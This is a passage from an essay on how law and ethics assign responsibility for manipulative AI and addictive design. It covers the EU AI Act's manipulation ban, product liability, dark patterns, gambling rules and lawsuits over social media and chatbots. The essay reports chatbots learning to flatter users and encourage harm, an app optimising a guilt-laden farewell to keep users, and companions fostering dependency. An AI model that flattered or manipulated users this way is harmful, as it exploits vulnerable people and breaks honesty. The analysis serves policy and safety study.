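Defenders of the designer reply can answer that the company won't stay ignorant for long, because someone will eventually look at the results and see which farewell performs best. If she leaves it running, the company can no longer attribute the choice to the program alone.

The conclusion depends on why she leaves the message in place. She may have more urgent faults to fix. But if she keeps it *because* guilt keeps users from leaving, she has now chosen what the program selected. From then on, the company is using the message much as a manufacturer uses a fanfare that it knows makes losses feel like wins.

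The designer reply can also start before anyone reads a message. A company that sets a program to keep people in the app by any means that works may already be reckless enough to count as a manipulator on Marcia Baron's account. This is the best version of the reply for such systems. It fits the chat app better than it fits OpenAI, which had a reward signal that restrained flattery and a written policy against it, and which was at fault mainly for misjudging the warning signs. But this version makes the intention very general. The company intended people to stay, and guilt happened to be one of the means that worked.

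The effect can also be hard to find. OpenAI's own tests and its trial with users both looked good. In the experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find, on average, two in which the chatbot encouraged someone to do harm, and would have about a 13% chance of finding none (0.98¹⁰⁰). A company can have excellent figures for most users and sincerely not know what its system does to a small group.

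After the experiments of 2024 and the GPT-4o update, a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval knows that the chatbot may learn to flatter users, even if nobody can predict the exact words. Failing to check for this might once have been careless, but it begins to look reckless. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a launch. Such tests shorten the time a harmful feature can go unnoticed, but they do not help people who encountered it before anyone tested for it.

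## How law assigns responsibility without proof of intent

A court may make a company pay for its users' injuries even when nobody can prove that the company meant to hurt them, depending on the area of law.

Many serious crimes require a guilty mind. Under England's Theft Act 1968, a thief must act dishonestly and "with the intention of permanently depriving the other of it". Someone who mistakenly takes another person's suitcase at an airport hasn't stolen it.

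Claims for compensation usually don't require proof of intent. A person is *negligent* if she fails to take the care a reasonable person would take to avoid a foreseeable harm. If she leaves her suitcase on a dark staircase and a neighbour trips over it and breaks his wrist, she may have to compensate him even though she didn't mean to hurt him.

*Product liability* can go further, because the victim may not have to prove carelessness. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage and requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. An app that develops dangerous behaviour through learning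 after launch can therefore be defective, but the victim still has to prove that the defect caused her injury. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a gambler who lost her savings at a slot machine.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. The ban applies if four conditions hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
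2. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

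The second and third conditions seem to conflict, because "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have a purpose, which "or the effect" seems to make unnecessary. One could reconcile them by requiring that a company choose the manipulative technique on purpose, but not that it want the distortion that follows. On that reading, the ban would not cover the chat app whose program selected a guilt-inducing farewell, because nobody at the company chose to use guilt.

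The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal for this ban covered only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to change behaviour. Lawmakers later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, rejects the narrow reading and interprets purposeful techniques as those that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. It adds that the ban covers systems that "manipulate individuals without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn to manipulate from its training data, for example, or because people rate manipulative answers more highly. The company's intent is enough to meet the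 third condition, but it is not required.

The word "objectively" makes the purpose a property of the technique rather than of somebody's mind, much as Klenk's later theory replaces a manipulator's aim with a function. The Commission also allows that the "objective" in the third condition may belong to the provider, the business using the system or the system itself.

It gives the example of a well-being chatbot built to support a healthy lifestyle. If the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water, and a heart attack is foreseeable, the ban can apply even though the provider wanted to improve their health. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so it would protect someone like Mollie, who understood her chances and kept playing.

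### What replaces intent

The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It doesn't define "incidental". The guilt-inducing farewell might count as incidental when it first appeared in the app, but it could hardly count as incidental after the program had selected it.

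Even then, the ban would probably not apply, because delaying someone's goodbye by a minute is not a significant harm. The Commission similarly says that the ban may cover an AI companion that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. It does not extend the ban to a companion that is merely more appealing because it seems human, as long as the app avoids other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

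The Commission also asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A provider is not responsible for a user's depression caused by events in her life that the provider could neither know about nor control. A company that never intended to manipulate anyone can therefore still break the law, but one that tested its system and took sensible precautions has a good defence.

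Intent can also affect the punishment, because Article 99(7) of the Act requires the authority that sets the fine to consider whether a company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. A judge who followed that advice might give the word "purposefully" more weight than the Commission does.

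### Criticism of the wording

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised an earlier draft of the Act for not defining terms such as "purposefully manipulative", a phrase the final Act doesn't define either. They would judge a system's purpose from its behaviour, using Carroll and colleagues' ideas of incentive, intent and covertness. An authority would then need no evidence of what anyone was thinking.

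They also argue that the law should protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. A feed might gradually change what someone wants, and she might act on her new wishes only years later. By then, it would be hard to show that the feed had distorted any particular decision.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries that a chatbot used for therapy could deepen a user's despair over months of conversation, even if each message seems insignificant. He accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will prevent this kind. He also doubts that telling users they are talking to a machine will protect them, since some evidence suggests that such labels increase their trust. In its guidelines, the Commission partly addresses his concern by recognising that psychological harm can build up slowly, but an authority would still have to connect the harm to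 a manipulative technique.

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the conditions set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements. Nobody yet has much experience applying them. The ban took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it only began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Some consultation respondents had raised concerns about addictive design and AI companions. The Commission concluded that the ban already covers the most harmful examples and promised to monitor both. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices.

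An ordinary slot machine probably falls outside the AI Act, because it looks up results in a table and infers nothing from the player's behaviour. But a separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation could apply to a similar machine. For example, the European Commission describes a game that analyses each child's behaviour and creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

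### California's definition of a dark pattern

A *dark pattern* is a screen design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a bright "accept" button beside a barely visible "refuse". The California Consumer Privacy Act defines it as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Under the state's privacy regulations, a business's intent is a factor to consider but is "not determinative". An interface that nobody planned to have this effect may still be a dark pattern if the business learns of the effect and doesn't fix it.

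Under the Act, a person who agrees to something through a dark pattern has not consented. This protects her even if no one is found to have behaved badly. The rule is narrower than the European ban because it covers only privacy choices, but it doesn't require significant harm.

### Banning a feature whatever its purpose

Regulators can avoid the question of intent by banning particular features. Since October 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission has required online slot games to leave at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one spin and the next. It has also banned automatic play, controls that let players speed up the result, and celebrations of payouts no larger than the stake.

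Britain's time limit allows at most 1,440 spins an hour. A player who stopped the reels early on the Ontario machine that Harrigan and Dixon timed could make about 2,400, so the same limit would cut her maximum expected hourly loss by 40%. It would not affect a player who let each spin run for its usual three seconds. The rule on celebrations would affect that player more, because most of the machine's celebrations are for losses when all 15 lines are in play.

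In 2023 the Gambling Commission reported that people were playing less intensely after the changes and had not raised their stakes to compensate. This is encouraging, but the regulator was assessing its own policy. It had also introduced several rules at once, so the result can't show how much any one of them helped. It also can't show whether fewer people came to serious harm.

Since 2025, Britain has also limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for younger adults. On a game with a house edge of 5%, the limits on speed and stakes together cap the expected loss at £360 an hour for the older group and £144 for the younger. These are still large sums, but a regulator can enforce the limits without finding out what a designer intended.

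In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of its 2026 rules on humanlike AI services. The draft prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce dependence. It also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A company could deny having a prohibited goal, but anyone could check whether the reminder appeared without having to prove the company's intent.

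### The trials over addictive social media

Thousands of American lawsuits allege that social media companies knowingly set out to addict children. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and that the companies deny designing their platforms to be addictive.

The first trial ended in March 2026, when jurors in Los Angeles decided that both Meta and YouTube had been negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. To find a company negligent, a jury has to decide that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm, whether or not anybody wanted the plaintiff to become ill or addicted.

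State of mind matters more when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. California's Civil Code allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's rights or safety, so a company that knew its product was dangerous and didn't care could meet this test without wishing to injure anyone.

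News reports can make a verdict sound more like a finding of intent than it is. Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* describes the Los Angeles verdict as the first time a jury found that companies were engineering social media to take advantage of developing brains. The plaintiff may have alleged this, but a finding of negligence doesn't establish it. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The companies have said they plan to appeal.

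The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case about harm to children and imposed a $375 million penalty. The state had sued under its Unfair Practices Act, which defines a deceptive practice as a misleading statement "knowingly made". This requires more than negligence, but a company can know that a statement is misleading without wanting to hurt the people who believe it.

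Most of the money so far has come from settlements, which end a dispute without deciding whether the allegations were true. State attorneys general settled a federal case against Meta on 26 August 2026. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the amount at $17.1 billion, while The Korea Times reports up to $18 billion in settlements with nearly every state and territory. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. Morris reports that Meta will withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube make similar agreements, and that Florida rejected the offer as too small.

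A second Los Angeles trial was due to hear the claims of two teenagers, known as S.J. and K.D.B. Meta settled with both around the time jury selection began in October, leaving Snap as the only defendant expected to face trial. Morris cites a Bloomberg report from November that about 9,800 personal injury cases were still pending against the four largest companies.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Courts have considered similar claims about chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the app was defective and that the companies had been negligent. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design, but dismissed the claim that the companies had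 intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the evidence. But the ruling suggests a family can sue over a chatbot's design even if they can't support a claim that the company meant to cause distress.

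The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* have also claimed negligence and defective design. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its protections against conversations about suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility for their son's death and argues that he misused ChatGPT. Proof that the company deliberately made its product less safe would strengthen the parents' case for punishment, but their claim for compensation doesn't depend on it.

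An official can also find that a machine contributed to a death without asking who was at fault. Krook describes how Instagram and Pinterest recommended more than 20,000 images and videos about self-harm to a British teenager. A coroner found that this material contributed to her death. An inquest establishes how someone died, and the law forbids the coroner from deciding whether anyone is liable.

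### Foreseeability and continuing control

Voinea, Register and colleagues argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) that chatbot companies can be morally responsible for harm they never intended. They hold that people have a duty to prevent harm from what they create if a reasonably prudent person could foresee the harm and the creators have enough control to reduce the risk.

Chatbot companies have more control over their products than novelists or video game makers do. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported a rise in suicides among young men. Goethe could not watch his readers or change the copies they already owned, though he could have revised a later edition. The makers of an online game can look for harmful patterns in how people play and then change the rules. A chatbot company can also monitor individual conversations as they happen.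 When users complained that Replika's chatbots were sexually harassing them, the company updated the software to reduce erotic role play.

Voinea and colleagues accept the objection that users help write these conversations, so the company controls the content less than a novelist controls a book. They also accept that automatic monitoring can miss sarcasm and that some harms are impossible to predict. But a company can foresee that some users will become deeply attached to a chatbot without knowing which ones. It can also give the chatbot safeguards and change them when they fail.

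Voinea and colleagues argue that companies design chatbots to blur the line between fiction and reality. The chatbot remembers earlier conversations, flatters the user and writes to her in a window like the one she uses for messages from friends. Character.AI displays a warning that its characters make everything up, so the company might argue that its users know the chatbot is fictional. But one line of warning seems a weak defence if the rest of the design makes it easy to forget.

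On this argument, a company does not escape responsibility by giving up control. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may be unable to correct it later, much as Goethe could not correct the copies he had sold. But the developer could have foreseen this, and so has more reason to be careful before the release. A company also cannot escape responsibility by refusing to look at its data, because the test is what a prudent person would foresee.

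The same reasoning applies to gambling. A casino that tracks players with loyalty cards can see who is losing heavily night after night and can intervene, even though its slot machines can't foresee anything.

### How much should intent matter?

Rules based on effects are practical because intent is hard to prove. The inventor of the virtual reel described in the patent the false impression it was meant to create, but such written evidence is unusual. In most large companies, decisions pass through many people, and when a program selects a harmful message, there may be no intent to find. A law that required intent would give companies a reason not to investigate what their systems do. It would also fail people harmed unintentionally, whose injuries are the same as if someone had intended them.

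The case for requiring intent is strongest when the law punishes someone. It is unfair to treat someone who made an honest, reasonable mistake like someone who set out to exploit customers. Rules based on effects could also cover harmless persuasion, since almost any effective advertisement leads someone to buy something they later regret. A charity might abandon a moving appeal if it were held responsible for every donor who gave more than they could afford.

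The European rules try to avoid this by requiring significant harm and exempting lawful persuasion. For example, the Commission says the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. But requiring significant harm also makes it harder to act against a chatbot that does a little damage every day, which is Krook's concern.

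The fairness objection is much weaker against compensation and design rules than against punishment. A manufacturer can pay for an injury or slow down a slot machine without accepting that it is wicked. But rules that ban a feature also restrict people who were never at risk. A tourist who enjoys fast spins and can afford to lose has to wait 2.5 seconds like everyone else. This small inconvenience is justified only if there is evidence that the delay protects players who can't stop.
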